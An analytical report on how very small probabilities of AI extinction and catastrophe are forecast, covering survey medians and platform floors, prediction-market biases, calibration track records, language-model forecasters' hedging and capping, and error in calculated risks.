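| Forecast | Median | With a 0.1% floor | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1,000 times |
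| Catastrophe by 2030, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10 times |
| Extinction by 2030, AI experts | 0.02% | 0.1% | 5 times |
| Extinction by 2050, superforecasters | 0.03% | 0.1% | 3.3 times |
| Catastrophe by 2030 with slow progress, 2026 panel | 0.08% | 0.1% | 1.25 times |

Every full-group median for 2100 would stay the same. Only the 0.088% median for 2100 from the 16 superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores would rise, by about a seventh. Hadshar cautions that those scores may partly reflect how well people in a small social circle know each other's views.

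Among people who answered in percentages, the median probability is tiny mainly when a question sets a deadline within a few years and requires an enormous number of deaths. For 2050, only the superforecasters' median for extinction is below 0.1%. Medians for questions about millions of deaths or $100 billion in damage are well above the floor, including for 2030. By contrast, the public's "1 in X" answers were far below the floor even for 2100.

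The floor would still erase differences between forecasts for 2100 that the median doesn't show. The superforecasters who said one in 5 million, one in 100 billion and zero would all appear at 0.1%. The mean wouldn't show this loss either, because the floor can raise a mean by at most 0.1 percentage points.

A floor of 0.1% would also distort comparisons between AI and other threats. The superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction by 2100 were 0.074% for nuclear war, 0.01% for engineered pathogens and 0.0043% for natural disasters such as asteroid strikes. By these figures, AI is about 5 times as likely to cause extinction as nuclear war, 38 times as likely as engineered pathogens and 88 times as likely as natural disasters. With the floor, the AI forecast would stay the same but the other three would rise to 0.1%, so AI would appear less than 4 times as likely as any of them. A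 funder who used the floored numbers would underestimate the risk from AI relative to the other threats.

### The dispute of September 2026

The estimates that reach the public are usually much higher than these. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post that accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and that many people saw Hubinger's statement as either a public relations blunder or fear marketing before Anthropic's planned stock market listing.

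Other estimates circulated alongside Hubinger's 10% as if they answered the same question, but they differ in outcome, period and conditions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two more. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put extinction at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger's estimate is the lowest of the four, but it is still at least twice what the median expert on the 2026 panel gave for the much less severe event of catastrophe by 2050, assuming rapid progress.

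Axios suggests that people inside an AI lab may say 10% to mean that they are extremely uncertain, while outsiders compare the figure with the risk they would accept from an airplane or a drug. If so, that 10% is as hard to interpret as a 0.1% from someone using a forecasting website that accepts nothing lower.

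## Track records of low forecasts on platforms and markets

Past forecasts should help readers interpret a number like 0.1%. If events given a 0.1% chance happen about once in a thousand times, readers can take a new 0.1% forecast at face value. If they happen once in fifty times, or never, readers can adjust the new forecast up or down. But a track record can only include probabilities that the platform accepts, and very unlikely events happen too rarely to give readers many cases to learn from.

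### The lowest number each platform accepts

Metaculus limits forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions and on each option of a multiple-choice question. Numeric questions also have a floor, because the site adds a small amount of probability, spread evenly across the range, to every forecast. If a forecaster is certain that a quantity won't fall in the lowest tenth of the range, the forecast still gives that tenth roughly 0.1%.

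If forecasts were limited to between 1% and 99%, the worst score on Metaculus's main scale would be −564 instead of −897. Metaculus warns users that moving from 1% to 0.1% adds only 0.009 to the log score if the event doesn't happen and subtracts 2.3 if it does. The lower forecast therefore improves the average score only if such events happen less than about once in 255 times.

Prediction markets have a smallest price step, which sets a floor on the probabilities they can show. A contract pays $1 if the event happens, so traders read a price of 2 cents as a probability of 2%. The US exchange Kalshi once used a minimum step of 1 cent on all markets. It now sets the step for each market, and many markets have finer steps near $0 and $1 than in the middle, because a small price difference there is a large relative difference in probability. Polymarket's *Place Orders* lists steps from 10 cents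 down to a hundredth of a cent.

| Platform | Lowest probability above zero |
|---|---|
| Kalshi, with 1-cent steps | 1% |
| Metaculus | 0.1% |
| Kalshi and Polymarket, with their finest steps | 0.01% |

Even the finest step is a hundred times the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030.

### The floor on Metaculus' extinction questions

In January 2025, the Metaculus question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* had 1,285 forecasters and a community prediction of 1%, with a range from 0.1% to 8%. The lowest forecast the site accepts is 0.1%. If the range covers the middle half of the forecasts, as such ranges usually do, about a quarter or more of the forecasts were at that minimum.

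The floor didn't affect the headline figure, because the community prediction is a median. Metaculus' *FAQ* explains that the site keeps each person's latest forecast and gives newer ones more weight. By default, the site leaves out bots and withdraws any forecast that its author hasn't renewed for a tenth of the question's lifetime. On a question that stays open for 80 years, that takes eight years, so an extinction forecast can still count after several generations of AI models have come out.

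A narrower Metaculus question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, drew far fewer people. At about the same time, it had 44 forecasters, with a median of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1%. For the mean to be that high, the upper half of the forecasts must have averaged at least 37%. The median falls between the 0.38% that superforecasters gave in 2022 and the 3% that AI experts gave, but this does not confirm those estimates, because nobody can collect points after extinction and the scoring therefore favors the lowest allowed forecast whatever people believe.

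### Calibration on questions that resolve

Overall accuracy figures can't show whether a site's lowest forecasts are any good. Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its community prediction on questions that resolved in 2021, but Brier scores barely change when a small probability gets smaller.

The geopolitical tournaments behind the extremizing studies also provide one of the largest tests of calibration. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years. Confidence exceeded accuracy by about three percentage points, and the gap was largest for the most confident forecasts. An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year, and training and teamwork together reduced it to one percentage point.

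An error of three percentage points is excellent in the middle of the scale but would be large at the bottom. If events forecast at 1% happened 4% of the time, expected deaths would be four times what the forecasts implied. If events forecast at 0.1% happened 3.1% of the time, expected deaths would be 31 times what the forecasts implied. The three points are an average over all forecasts, so the error for very low ones could be smaller or larger.

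The half-million forecasts also covered only 344 questions, and all forecasts on the same question share one outcome. If each of the 344 events had a true probability of 0.1%, there would have been a 71% chance that none of them happened.

The individuals in these results were slightly too confident, but pooled forecasts tend to stay too close to 50%. A reader who wants to correct a low forecast therefore needs to know whether it came from one person or a crowd, because a correction that improves one would make the other worse.

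Results from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also show that good scores can be misleading. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known outcomes. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that predicted no change. The formula did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, so someone who always says that nothing will happen can have an excellent record until a disaster occurs.

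### Why market prices overstate unlikely events

Several things keep the market price of an unlikely event above its probability, even though traders have money at stake and so have a reason to avoid careless forecasts.

Researchers first noticed the favorite-longshot bias at racetracks, where people who bet on longshots lose a larger share of their money, on average, than people who bet on favorites. Some bettors overestimate small chances, and others enjoy holding a ticket that might pay fifty times its price. If enough of them buy, the price of an unlikely outcome rises above its probability, unless other traders sell enough to bring it back down.

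Betting against a disaster is expensive, though. Suppose "yes" trades at 2 cents in a market on whether some AI disaster will happen within five years. A trader who is certain that it won't has to buy "no" at 98 cents.

1. The trader buys 1,000 "no" contracts for $980.
2. Under the general formula in Kalshi's 2022 fee schedule, which is 7% of the price times one minus the price for each contract, the fee is $1.38.
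3. After five years, the contracts pay $1,000. The profit is $18.62.
4. In a savings account at 4% interest, the same $981.38 would have earned about $213.

The trader keeps the money in the bank, and the price stays at 2 cents even though the trader knows it should be zero. At this interest rate, the trade beats the bank only if the market resolves in less than about six months. In a five-year market, a trader certain of "no" would need to sell "yes" at about 18 cents to match the savings account. At a price of 2 cents, the seller ties up 98 cents per contract and the buyer only 2 cents, so the seller gives up 49 times as much interest while waiting.

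Waiting costs the seller much more than fees do in this example, and some markets charge lower fees. Polymarket charges no trading fee on geopolitical markets, or to traders whose orders wait for someone else to accept them. A platform could remove most of the cost of waiting by paying interest on the money it holds. The seller would still face the risk that the platform wrongly resolves the question to "yes". A 1% chance of that would reduce the expected profit from $20 to $10, before fees.

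Smaller price steps don't help much with these problems. A trader can now sell "yes" at a tenth of a cent on some markets, but earns only 0.1%, about what a 4% savings account pays in nine days. For a distant event, forgone interest therefore sets a higher effective minimum price than the price step does.

Reluctant sellers alone can't keep the trading price up, because every trade needs a buyer, but a market can display a probability at which nobody has traded. Polymarket shows the midpoint between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller will accept, unless the two are more than 10 cents apart. If buyers offer 0.1 cents and sellers want 3.9 cents, the site shows 2%.

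Gaps between buying and selling prices are widest, relative to the price, for unlikely outcomes. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) sorted Polymarket's outcomes into ten groups by probability. In the lowest group, half the gap was between 6.5% and 9% of the price, about ten times as much as for US stocks. Dubach thinks this reflects a shortage of traders willing to keep offers open more than a fondness for long shots. The sample covers 600 markets over 28 days, so it provides little evidence about markets that stay open for years. The two explanations are also hard to separate because Polymarket's public data feed correctly identifies whether the buyer or the seller started a trade only 59% of the time. An analyst who relies on it therefore can't tell whether eager buyers are pushing up the price.

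A market price of 2% on a distant AI catastrophe is compatible with a widespread belief that the probability is near zero. It is safer to read the price as a rough upper limit on the probability that well-funded skeptics assign than as an estimate of the risk. Even that reading fails if the question is about extinction, because no one who bet on extinction could collect.

### The Olympiad forecast

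Participants in the 2022 tournament also forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for high-school students. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

Taken alone, the miss is weak evidence of bad calibration. Someone who correctly gives 2.3% to each of 38 independent events has a 59% chance of seeing at least one happen. A forecaster with no such misses among hundreds of 2.3% forecasts would be forecasting too high.

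How much a reader should learn from the miss depends on what else might explain it. Suppose a reader was 90% sure that the superforecasters' low forecasts about AI were accurate, and gave a 10% chance that events of this kind happen a quarter of the time. The gold medal should raise the probability they give the second explanation from 10% to 55%. If the superforecasters had said 0.1% instead of 2.3%, it would have risen to 97%. This is why very low forecasts put a forecaster's reputation at risk. A floor protects forecasters from that risk, because if the event happened, someone who believed one in a million but had to enter 0.1% would look a thousand times less wrong than they were.

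The miss is more informative because both groups underestimated every score in the tournament's other resolved AI questions, which covered the language-model tests MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If the four outcomes are treated as independent, the experts' forecasts made the full set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did. The outcomes were not independent, because faster progress in language models raised all four results. The table is therefore better evidence that superforecasters misjudged the speed of AI in general than that they misjudge small probabilities. The participants did not underestimate every technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured directly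 from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount.

A forecast of extinction depends on how fast AI advances, whether a very capable AI would try to kill people, and whether anyone could stop it. The Olympiad result is evidence about the first but hardly about the other two. It is a good reason to raise the superforecasters' near-term figures, which relied on powerful AI being far away, and a weaker reason to raise their figure for 2100.

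The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their forecasts of long-term risk, so trusting the best forecasters does not settle the matter. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. If it happens, the result will favor the experts by nine to one. If it doesn't, the result will favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one, because both groups expected it not to happen. Forecasters who give low probabilities can therefore lose credibility on one question and need many more to regain it.

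### How many questions it takes to check a small probability

If each of n independent events has probability p, the chance that none occurs is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So if none of the events happens, a researcher needs about 3/p questions to support the claim "under p" at 95% confidence.

| Claim | Independent questions needed, with no event |
|---|---|
| Under 1% | 299 |
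| Under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Under 0.01% | About 30,000 |
| Under one in a million | About 3 million |

If even one of the events happened, the number of questions needed to support "under 0.1%" would rise to about 4,700. If all 38 resolved questions in the tournament had concerned unlikely events and none had happened, they would have supported only "under 7.6%". All 172 questions would have supported "under 1.7%" on the same assumptions.

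Even a record of 3,000 events that all failed to happen would support a claim only about their average probability. Suppose 2,970 of the events were practically impossible and the other 30 had a probability of 3% each. The average would be 0.03%, and there would be a 40% chance that none of the events happened, but a forecast of "under 0.1%" would be far too low for each of those 30. A question about AI extinction could easily be one of them, since it differs so much from the elections and currency movements that fill most track records.

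Better statistics can't fully replace the missing outcomes. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, a paper on forecasts of quantities such as rainfall, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) cite a proof that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one that is wrong only at the extremes. They show that combining several rules doesn't solve the problem. A forecast can also pass the usual calibration checks and still be wrong about extremes.

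They propose splitting the check in two. A researcher first compares how often outcomes exceed a high threshold with the frequency the forecasts implied. Then, among the outcomes that exceed the threshold, the researcher checks whether the forecasts gave the right probabilities for how far they exceeded it. Both checks are necessary because a forecaster can predict the right number of floods and still misjudge how severe they will be.

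The same method could apply to AI accidents. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance that AI kills more than a thousand people in a given year, and a 1% chance that such an accident, if it happens, kills more than a million. Together these imply a 0.01% chance of an accident that kills more than a million people that year. Checking the second number directly would take about 300 accidents with more than a thousand deaths. If the first number is right, that many accidents would take about 30,000 years to occur, so splitting the forecast doesn't by itself reduce the data needed.

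The saving comes from assuming that the largest events follow the same pattern as moderately large ones. Allen and colleagues connect their method to a branch of statistics that makes this assumption, and they test the method on European rainfall. The assumption is reasonable for rain because the same physics produces heavy and very heavy storms. It is much less secure for AI, because a system that deliberately tries to kill everyone may have little in common with one that causes an accident in a hospital or a power grid.

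### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count similar past events, but there are no past cases of human extinction caused by AI, and nobody agrees on what would count as similar. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves the personal judgment of forecasters, whose skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to rare or unprecedented events.

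Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasters have little to lose by overstating a remote risk, and that people who study AI risk may have chosen the field because they already considered the risk high. They argue that a government restricting what companies and citizens may do owes them a justification they can examine, and that a forecaster's intuition isn't one. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile over a wide range of estimates, including very low ones, without concluding that the risk is zero.

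Defenders of the forecasts can reply that a decision often implies a probability even if nobody states one. In the earlier example, a funder must choose between removing a tenth of the extinction risk and funding a health program that is certain to save 10,000 lives. If the funder counts only the expected deaths of people now alive, choosing the health program makes sense only if the risk is below 1 in 80,000. The funder makes that judgment even if the number is never discussed. This reply is weaker against the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor favor, since a measure that also reduces ordinary harms may be worth adopting at any level of extinction risk.

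Another reply is that the usual alternative to numbers is words, which are harder to check. Moore and colleagues note that verbal estimates are difficult to score and combine, and that they make it unclear what counts as a good forecast. If the superforecasters had called Olympiad gold "unlikely", nobody could say how wrong they were, or that the experts had done better. This is a good argument for collecting and publishing probabilities, but it doesn't show that a government should base a law on them.

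Many of the disputed expert forecasts, such as 3% or 10%, are high enough that researchers can test calibration at those levels with a few hundred questions. But those tests would use other questions, and results from the 2022 tournament have so far shown no link between accuracy on such questions and beliefs about extinction, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor on this point.

Their objection matters most when a decision depends on which order of magnitude is right. The tournament's medians for AI extinction by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, are both far above the funder's threshold of 1 in 80,000, so anyone who accepts either figure should choose the safety program. Anyone who accepts the public's answer of 1 in 30 million, which is far below the threshold, should choose the health program. The funder cannot use any existing track record to decide which of these groups to believe.

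## AI forecasters: how language models state small probabilities

AI forecasters answer questions far faster and more cheaply than people do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one that, in July 2026, took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance that colds will become half as common by 2040. AI forecasters are also close to the best humans on ordinary questions. In a Metaculus tournament in early 2026, ten of the best did slightly worse as a team than ten human professionals on 99 shared questions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

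That record provides little evidence about very small probabilities. The software around a language model can change the model's answer several times before anyone sees it, and developers choose most of those changes to suit questions with probabilities well above 1%.

### From question to number

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. It works like this:

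1. Ten copies of a language model research the question separately. Each chooses its own web searches, reads the results and writes down a probability with its reasons.
2. The software averages the ten probabilities.
3. A supervising model looks for disagreements, such as two different base rates, and runs more searches to settle them. Its revised forecast replaces the average only if it reports high confidence in the change.
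4. A formula moves the result away from 50%.

Some builders also cap the forecast by raising any number below a fixed minimum to that minimum and lowering any number above a fixed maximum to that maximum. They add this cap to whatever limits the website already has.

According to Metaculus, its own bots search once, forecast five times with the same prompt and submit a pooled answer. The prompt asks for the answer in the form "Probability: ZZ%", from 0 to 100. A model may interpret "ZZ" as a whole number, which would make 1% the smallest answer above zero.

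The choice of average matters as much for language models as it does for people, because a single run that misreads an article can dominate the mean. Software failures can also distort forecasts. One builder told Metaculus that an expensive model used up the day's budget after about four questions, and that every later forecast silently defaulted to 50%.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to answer yes or no, then calculate the probability it assigns to each word, so the model doesn't have to write a number. This method can produce a probability as small as one in a million, though such a number isn't necessarily accurate.

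### From overconfidence to hedging

The earliest models, those of GPT-3's generation, were overconfident and favored very high and very low probabilities, according to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*. Later models had the opposite problem.

By 2024, developers were reporting that models avoided probabilities below about 5% even when the evidence supported them. In the third quarter of that year, Metaculus compared top bots with ten professional forecasters on 113 questions. The professionals were willing to forecast probabilities below 2% or above 90%, while the bots stayed closer to 50%.

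This kind of hedging may not show up as bad calibration. A model that assigns 5% to every event in a mix of 1% and 9% events can be right on average, but a reader can't tell which events have the 1% chance.

Alur and colleagues found the same habit in 2025. In one example, OpenAI's o3 model forecast whether a swimming world record that had stood for 14 years would survive another month. It calculated that such a record had about a 0.13% chance of being broken in any given week, or roughly 0.6% over the month. It then allowed for major competitions and possible errors on Wikipedia, and finally lowered the record's chance of surviving from 98% to 97% to hedge against unknowns. That left a 3% chance of a new record, about five times the historical rate. Some increase made sense because the Paris Olympics fell in that month, but no evidence supported the last percentage point. The researchers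 suspect that the habit comes from training models on human ratings of their answers. Changing the prompt did little to reduce it.

Reports from 2026 are more mixed. One builder told Metaculus that switching to Claude Opus 4.6 had hurt performance because the model was overconfident. Another had allowed forecasts as extreme as 0.1% and 99.9%, and thought it made little difference. Such builders rarely had the means to run controlled tests, and their anecdotes don't show how often events happen when a current model assigns them a 0.1% probability.

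### What recalibration gains

The usual cure for hedging is Platt scaling, which fits a straight line to log-odds:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

A developer chooses the values of a and b that score best on questions that have already resolved. If b is zero, the adjustment is the same as extremizing with 50% as the reference. Alur and colleagues set a to about 1.73, a value that Neyman and a co-author had proposed, and the system's Brier score improved from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

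Metaculus also found that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores, by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), it improved the scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, but those of three trained models by only 0.001 to 0.007, because the trained models had already learned to use the probability scale.

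Correcting for hedging can also make forecasts worse. Yuan and colleagues found that Platt scaling worsened the Brier score of a GPT-5.1-based forecaster by 1.7%. In Metaculus's spring 2026 survey, bots that extremized tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.30), although this could easily be due to chance. Several builders tried extremizing that season and dropped it. If newer models hedge less, a correction designed for older ones will make their forecasts too extreme.

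We can't learn much about small probabilities from these gains, because the Brier score barely changes in that range. Alur and colleagues found that the largest gains came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. By their figures, moving a correct forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% improves the score by 0.000024. Moving one from 49.7% to 38.1% improves it by 0.102, over 4,000 times as much.

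The line still extends to the smallest probabilities. When *a* is 1.73, a forecast of 1% becomes about one in 2,900. The best value of *a* for the AIA Forecaster's benchmark was 2.27. It improved the overall score only modestly but would turn the same 1% into one in 34,000.

The right correction also depends on the questions. When Alur and colleagues fitted their correction to one benchmark and applied it to another, the gain was about half as large as when they used the same benchmark for both. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) deals with this by testing a separate adjustment to b for each of nine sources of questions, which isn't possible for human extinction.

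### What a cap gains

The survey evidence for capping is weak. After the fall 2025 tournament, Metaculus surveyed 39 builders and reported that 38% of the prize winners capped their forecasts. Among the winners, capping had a correlation of 0.48 with the final score, the strongest of any practice. In Metaculus's spring 2026 survey, the correlation was −0.03. That survey tested 33 features, and none was significant after correcting for the number of tests. If the fall survey tested as many features and none of them mattered, there was still about a 15% chance that at least one would look as convincing as capping did.

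Caps on extreme probabilities probably still help, because bots sometimes submit near-certain forecasts after mistaking an open question for a resolved one or confusing thousands with millions. Under the log score, one such error can cancel a season of small gains.

Metaculus' surveys counted any minimum or maximum as a cap, so they didn't distinguish between a bot with a 5% minimum and one with a 0.5% minimum. The right limit depends on how often the bot is badly wrong. The table shows how often events that a bot gives a 0.1% chance would have to happen for a cap to improve its average score.

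| Cap raises 0.1% to | Log score improves if events happen more than | Brier score improves if events happen more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Once in 255 times | Once in 182 times |
| 2% | Once in 157 times | Once in 95 times |
| 5% | Once in 79 times | Once in 39 times |

Suppose the events a bot gives a 0.1% chance happen once in 50 times. Clipping its forecasts so that none is below 5% would improve its log score on these events but worsen its Brier score. In an ordinary set of forecasts, most numbers are already within the limits, so clipping may have little effect. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), which combines language models with other sources of forecasts, clipping changed the Brier score by only 0.00004.

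Caps can also improve scores when a dataset records some outcomes wrongly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) finds that clipped forecasts can then get a better log score than the true probabilities. If a website resolves one question in 200 the wrong way, it will record one-in-a-million events as having happened about 0.5% of the time, so a forecast of about 0.5% has the best expected log score.

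### Why the same cap ruins a forecast of extinction

A cap tuned in this way mostly reflects how often the bot or the website makes mistakes, which is appropriate for a tournament. In the second quarter of 2025, 20% of the yes-or-no questions in the Metaculus bot tournament resolved yes, so many of the events a builder used to tune a cap there were far more likely than 1%.

If the same bot were asked about human extinction from AI and its research led to a probability of one in a million, a 2% minimum would raise the expected deaths implied by its forecast from 8,000 to 160 million. In a tournament of 297 questions, the change would worsen the average Brier score by 0.0000013, so the builder would never notice it from the scores.

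If a bot misreads one question in 50, that is a fair reason to distrust its forecast of one in a million, but it doesn't make 2% a better estimate. When the bot has misread a question about extinction, its answer tells us almost nothing about the risk, and readers are left with whatever they believed before asking. A person can also check whether the bot understood one important question, which is impractical for the hundreds in a tournament.

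### What training teaches about the far tail

Developers can also train a model on resolved questions, using its score as the reward. How strongly training changes a forecast depends on how quickly the expected score changes with the model's log-odds. For a forecast q and a true probability p, the magnitude of that rate is 2|q − p|q(1 − q) under the Brier score and |q − p| under the log score.

| Forecast | True probability | Push under Brier score | Push under log score |
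|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | One in a million | 0.000002 | 0.001 |

The Brier score corrects the error in the middle of the scale 25,000 times as strongly as the thousandfold error, and the log score corrects it 100 times as strongly. A log reward is therefore better for small probabilities, but a model trained with it still learns mainly from its errors on ordinary questions.

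In practice, developers train models on outcomes because nobody knows the true probabilities. As with human track records, a thousand questions on which nothing happens can barely distinguish one in a million from one in ten thousand. Whichever probability is right, training would push the forecasts down by smaller and smaller amounts, and the final number would depend largely on when the developer stopped. If the developer also limits the log score's penalty by treating every forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%, training doesn't reward the model for distinguishing between smaller probabilities.

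Weather forecasters have a related problem, even with far more data. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models were not calibrated for extreme wind speeds. Changing the training objective improved forecasts of extremes but worsened forecasts of common outcomes. A developer who wants good forecasts of AI catastrophe may face the same trade-off, with no record of catastrophes to check whether the change worked.

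### AI forecasts about AI

Some standard tests of AI forecasters include questions about AI disasters. ForecastBench, which Alur and colleagues used, draws its questions from prediction markets and public datasets. One question was whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country before 2025. A single forecast like this hardly affects the average score over 498 questions, so a system can match superforecasters on the whole benchmark whether it forecasts 1% or one in a million.

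Astral Codex Ten asked two commercial systems for the probability of a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen gave 2.2%. The author, who supports such a treaty, suspected that the question was too unlike those on which the systems had been shown to do well, but admitted that this belief was convenient. The two systems' agreement only weakly supports either number, because they may rely on similar models and use the same websites.

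### Do the parts add up?

Researchers can test a forecaster's consistency without waiting for an outcome, which makes such tests attractive for questions about extinction. Yuan and colleagues took 1,587 ForecastBench questions and had a model write related questions. Some were about the opposite outcome, some divided the possibilities into exclusive alternatives, and some formed a chain in which each event implied the next.

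The GPT-5.1 forecaster answered each question separately, and its answers often contradicted each other. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should sum to 100%, but the typical error (root mean square) was about 22 percentage points, and about 47 points for sets of three or more alternatives. Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model to read all the related forecasts, with the reasons for each, and revise them together. This reduced the typical errors to about 7 and 15 points and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasons, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%.

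These were general questions about subjects such as elections, prices and sports, so the results don't show how consistent the system would be about rare disasters. Even the improved errors are much larger than a probability of 0.1%. The measures also use percentage points, which makes contradictions between small probabilities look minor. If a model puts the probability of extinction at 0.1% by 2050 and 0.01% by 2100, the second figure is at least ten times too low to be consistent with the first, but the measured violation is only 0.09 points.

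Forcing a model's probabilities to sum to 100% can erase a small one. If a model gives 0.1% to extinction, 3% to a catastrophe with survivors and 99.9% to neither, the total is 103%. The nearest set of probabilities that sums to 100%, measured by squared distance, is 0%, 1.55% and 98.45%. This correction subtracts 1.45 percentage points from each outcome but stops at zero, so it reduces the probability of extinction from 0.1% to zero.

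A better test for this subject would compare answers in log-odds. Researchers could ask a system for the probability of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, through each of several routes and through any route, both as a percentage and as "1 in X". A system that always answered zero would be consistent, so passing wouldn't show that the forecasts were right. Failing would be more informative, because if a system gives 1% for every date and every route, the number probably comes from a cap or a habit of hedging, and readers shouldn't use it to calculate expected deaths.

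## Calculated risks and the chance that the calculation is wrong

Forecasters and language models reach most small probabilities by judgment. Physicists and engineers can sometimes calculate them by working out what would have to go wrong for a disaster to happen and how likely each failure is. The results can be far smaller than any probability a forecasting website accepts. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano told a conference in Oxford that the probability of a black-hole disaster at a particle collider was less than 10⁻⁴⁰. But the chance that a calculation is wrong is usually far greater than a probability this small.

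### From one in a billion to one in a million

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The probability a reader needs is then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

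Suppose the argument looks solid, and the reader sees only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is flawed. If it is flawed, the reader gives the catastrophe a probability of one in a thousand. The first term of the formula is just under one in a billion, and the second is one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's own figure, and the expected deaths among 8 billion people rise from 8 to about 8,000. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would hardly change the total, because 99.9% of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

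When a report puts the risk at one in a billion, allowing for error raises the total, because almost any probability a reader might assign if the argument is flawed is higher than that. For the same reason, allowing for error lowers a calculated probability that is very close to 100%. Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary probabilities, a mistake might also mean the true risk is lower than the calculated figure. In the middle of the scale, allowing for error barely matters, and might change 10% to 10.001%.

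Flawed arguments are common enough for this to matter. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers also escape retraction. Ord and colleagues look for errors in three places:

- **Calculation.** Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1–2% of the cases that researchers have checked, although lives depend on it. The paper therefore considers one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess for risk analysts.
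- **Model.** In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which also heats the Earth.

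An argument is sound only if all three of its parts are right. If each part has a 99.9% chance of being right, given that the earlier parts are, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of containing a flaw.

### Why the formula sets no universal floor

It is tempting to conclude that nobody should ever report less than one in a million. But that figure came from multiplying two guesses about one imaginary report, and other guesses give very different results:

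| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total, when the report gives one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | One in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | One in a million | Two in a billion |
| One in a million | 1 in 1,000 | Two in a billion |

If an argument fails, readers are left with what they believed before, just as they are when a bot has misread a question, and their earlier belief may also be that the probability is tiny. For example, someone who miscalculates the odds of a lottery still holds a ticket that will almost certainly lose. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to do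 so, and the expected losses balance out.

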